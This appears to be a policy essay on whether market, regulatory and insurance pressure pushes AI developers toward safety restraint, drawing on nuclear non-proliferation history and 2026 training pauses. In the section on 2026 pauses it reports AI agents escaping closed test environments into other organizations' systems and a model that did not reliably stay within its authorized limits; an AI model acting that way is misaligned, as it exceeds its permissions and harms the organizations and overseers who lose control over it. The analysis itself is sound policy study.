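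Business customers may partly make up for this. A bank that builds its telephone helpline on another company's model will get the blame if the helpline gives dangerous advice, so it has reason to spend money on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain as a game in which one company provides an AI model and several others compete to sell products based on it. Competition generally leads the sellers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. But the model's developer may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of the safety it provides. This result is theoretical, and the paper deals with toxic output, misuse and misinformation. It suggests that customers' caution only partly carries over to the developer, whose decisions matter most for more serious risks.

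### A better model is what the company sells

South Korean exporters had nothing to gain from a nuclear weapon, which would not have increased their sales. An AI developer's customers and investors could punish it for a dangerous model, but they also want a more capable model soon, so commercial exposure can reward faster development.

*Paths Untaken* lists conditions that seem to have helped people give up earlier technologies, including a long development period with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way. But AI developers can sell every intermediate version. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes gradually more valuable as its performance improves, and companies profit by making their models widely available.

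An invented example shows how the two effects of exposure can cancel out. Suppose a developer can release a model now or test it for three more months, which would lower the chance of a serious accident from 6 percent to 2 percent. An accident would cost the company $20 billion in lost business and fines, and other people $200 billion. Waiting would cost the company $3 billion, because some customers would switch permanently to a rival.

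For the company, the tests are worth 0.04 × 20 = $0.8 billion, less than the $3 billion they cost, so it releases the model. With everyone's losses included, they are worth 0.04 × 220 = $8.8 billion, and the company ought to wait. Now suppose the company's number of customers, its loss from an accident and its loss from waiting all double. The tests are then worth $1.6 billion to it and cost $6 billion, so it still releases the model, even though it is much more exposed.

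The result changes if rivals wait too, because customers have nowhere better to go and most sales are only postponed. If waiting in that case costs the original company $0.5 billion, it will run the tests for purely selfish reasons.

The example assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell and her coauthors acknowledged that this may be wrong, since a company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also noted that a leader with a long head start has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. The pressure should be strongest when several developers are close together and each fears losing its place.

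Solingen's stronger claim is that liberalizing governments see little use for a bomb in the first place. This has no counterpart among AI developers, because they exist to build more capable models. Her weaker claim could still hold for them. Commercial exposure may make a developer give in if someone with power over its market threatens it.

### No treaty, and rivals who keep working

South Korea did not lose export orders to Taiwan or Japan by giving up its reprocessing plant, but an AI developer that pauses gives its rivals time to catch up or take its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies delaying a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

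AI also has no counterpart to the NPT or the nuclear supplier rules. A treaty would be hard to write, partly because AI models become slightly more capable every few months, without a threshold as visible as a nuclear test.

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to enriched uranium. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers argues that governments probably cannot control access to chips as they do to uranium, because smugglers have already brought large numbers of them into China and better software can make up for weaker hardware.

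Hatz describes several proposals to fill the gap. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that a group of states regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stay outside. That would be the kind of market linkage Solingen describes. Hatz also reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the superpowers agreed on the NPT only once each could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

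### The pauses and delays of 2026

During tests and training in 2026, AI agents from several developers escaped their closed environments and entered other organizations' computer systems. The companies' responses offer some evidence of restraint, though their stated reasons were mostly technical.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026), published in TIME on 18 August, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

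OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September over security concerns. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents search its research systems for ways to escape, and they found several, including previously unknown software flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company barred internet access during frontier training.

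Both reports attribute the September pause to security failures and repairs, and neither mentions pressure from customers or investors. Such pressure may still have played a part, since a company has little reason to announce that it stopped work to calm its investors. OpenAI also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which probably made it think about its reputation. But the pause was short, and it covered training and internal use, so OpenAI could keep selling the models it had already released.

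Giving up a product costs a developer more than pausing training. In late September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. This case fits the commercial argument better than the training pauses do, because such a fault would hurt the buyer. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts, for example, needs the agent to respect its permissions. Market incentives should therefore work unusually well here, but the report does not say that any buyer asked for the delay.

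On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). It presented these steps as measures to improve security and make its models behave as intended.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that his company had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, and the company earns nearly all its money from advertising. He was therefore less exposed to investors and AI customers than Altman, yet he also held back a model. This is a single case, but it suggests that a leader may delay a model without much pressure from either group.

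Outsiders cannot see how AI developers made these decisions. An internal memo showing that a large customer had threatened to leave, or that the finance department had asked for a delay, would be much stronger evidence for the commercial explanation.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic weakened its formal commitment to pause six months before it paused some of its training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

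That condition reflects the problem in the invented example, where a developer with a close rival loses too much by waiting. *Nuclear Logics* makes a similar exception for a liberalizing government whose inward-looking neighbor is seeking a bomb. Most liberalizing governments had no such neighbor. But every leading AI developer has competitors, so Anthropic's exception could apply most of the time. The August pause shows the company was still willing to stop some work.

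On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI. Both men were willing to act alone on inspection, which drives away few customers, but left the pace of development to a joint agreement. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

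This pattern fits what Askell and her coauthors called a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each gains by being less careful than the rest. They expected cooperation to be easier when companies trust each other, share the gains, and would all suffer badly if nobody cooperated. They also expected it to be easier when a careful company loses little if the others are not careful, and when the others gain little by cheating. The last two conditions are hard to meet for a developer that depends heavily on its customers, because those customers can leave for a faster rival. Outside evaluators could at least increase trust by confirming that other companies are keeping their word.

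The call for coordination may also be self-interested, because a slower race would suit the leading companies. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as a way to preserve an American advantage. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues use this history to warn that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Companies that are behind could have the same suspicion. An agreement between companies to slow down might also need government approval, since antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from colluding.

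### Europe's power over market access

AI developers face the strongest form of market linkage in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The power to restrict access could matter more than the fines. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined at most €900 million. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, losing that market would cost it €6 billion a year in sales.

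The Commission soon drew attention to this power. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". OpenAI's second pause began about nine days later, but Regnier had not asked for a pause, and OpenAI had just discovered a specific failure in its own systems. Nothing in the public record of 2026 links a European threat to a developer's retreat as closely as the archives link the American ambassador's warnings to Park's retreat.

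In October the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes a dispute over whether the Commission had the authority to act. Some lawyers say that the EU's AI Act covers only models on the market. A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. At that point the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

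On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which of them were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that it could open investigations. As of 9 November, the two companies had received questions and warnings but had kept their European customers.

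A market ban works best against a model that a developer wants to sell. If OpenAI or Anthropic trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research, losing the right to sell that model in Europe would cost the company nothing. The Commission could still restrain a developer by also restricting its older models, which would reduce its European sales, but the dispute over testing shows how uncertain the Commission's authority would be.

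The Commission may also hesitate to use the power, because European companies that rely on a model would lose access to it. American wheat farmers were in a similar position in 1998, when they helped to weaken the sanctions on India and Pakistan. Weymouth argues in *Digital Disintegration* that a handful of companies control essential parts of the AI supply chain and operate beyond the reach of domestic regulation. If he is right, these companies may be as hard to punish as a country with a very large market.

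The EU has been firmer about a product with obvious victims. On 2 December 2026 it began to apply a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Legislators could define exactly what was forbidden, as in the NPT, but they would find it much harder to define a model that is too dangerous to train.

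### State laws, the White House accord and insurance

American states threaten smaller penalties. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The fines are at most a few million dollars, which is trivial for a company that earns billions. The disclosures could cost a company more than the fines if they gave customers, courts or insurers a reason to act against it.

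On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Nvidia designs most of the chips that the other signatories use. If it sold only to developers that passed their audits, the accord would start to resemble the nuclear suppliers' rules, but Nvidia would be turning away customers.

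Insurers would have a more direct financial reason to demand caution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers of AI companies probably favor short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, and that startups also feel pressure to survive. If the law required these companies to insure against catastrophes, insurers would set minimum safety measures as a condition of coverage. For a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year. If better security halved the risk, the premium could fall by $50 million, so the developer would have a reason to pay for that security before any accident happened.

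This only works if the insurer can estimate the risk, which is hard for an accident that has never happened. Askell and her coauthors also warned that some losses could be too large for any company or insurer to cover. The nuclear power industry faced the same problem. Hatz notes that nuclear liability rules often make the plant operator responsible, limit how much it must pay, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Similar rules for AI would bring insurers into the coalition that a developer depends on, but if the limit were low, taxpayers would bear the cost of the worst accidents.

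### Developers with less to lose

If commercial exposure encourages restraint, developers with fewer outside customers and investors should be less careful. Chatham House reports that governments are prioritizing "sovereign AI" and forming closer partnerships with domestic technology firms, which ties commercial and military work together. A developer that depends on state contracts resembles the television factory protected by a tariff. Foreign buyers cannot punish it, and the army may be its best customer. Its government might still restrain it, because rulers also have reason to fear a system they cannot control. That pressure would come from the state's view of its own security, as realists would expect.

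Publishers of open-weight models are harder for a market to discipline. They release a model's parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy or change it. The Commission could order a company to stop offering such a model, but the order would not remove copies already downloaded. Customers also have less influence, since many pay the publisher nothing. The company may earn money from advertising or cloud services, or may mainly want to win users from a rival.

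Open-weight models also limit what pressure on the more exposed companies can achieve. AI Frontiers points out that controls on the most advanced developers will accomplish less if open models that lag slightly behind are good enough for most business, military and illegal uses. Chatham House expects that a fall in AI share prices could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones, including open-source models. Investors who abandoned the leading companies might therefore help developers that are harder to restrain, much as sanctions on Iran helped the Revolutionary Guards.

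The events of 2026 do not offer a fair comparison between more and less exposed developers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Europe, so European law requires them to report serious incidents. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that other companies had incidents too, and that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A state laboratory with no European customers has no such duty. If it announced no incidents or pauses, it might have been careful, or it might have had some that people outside did not hear about.
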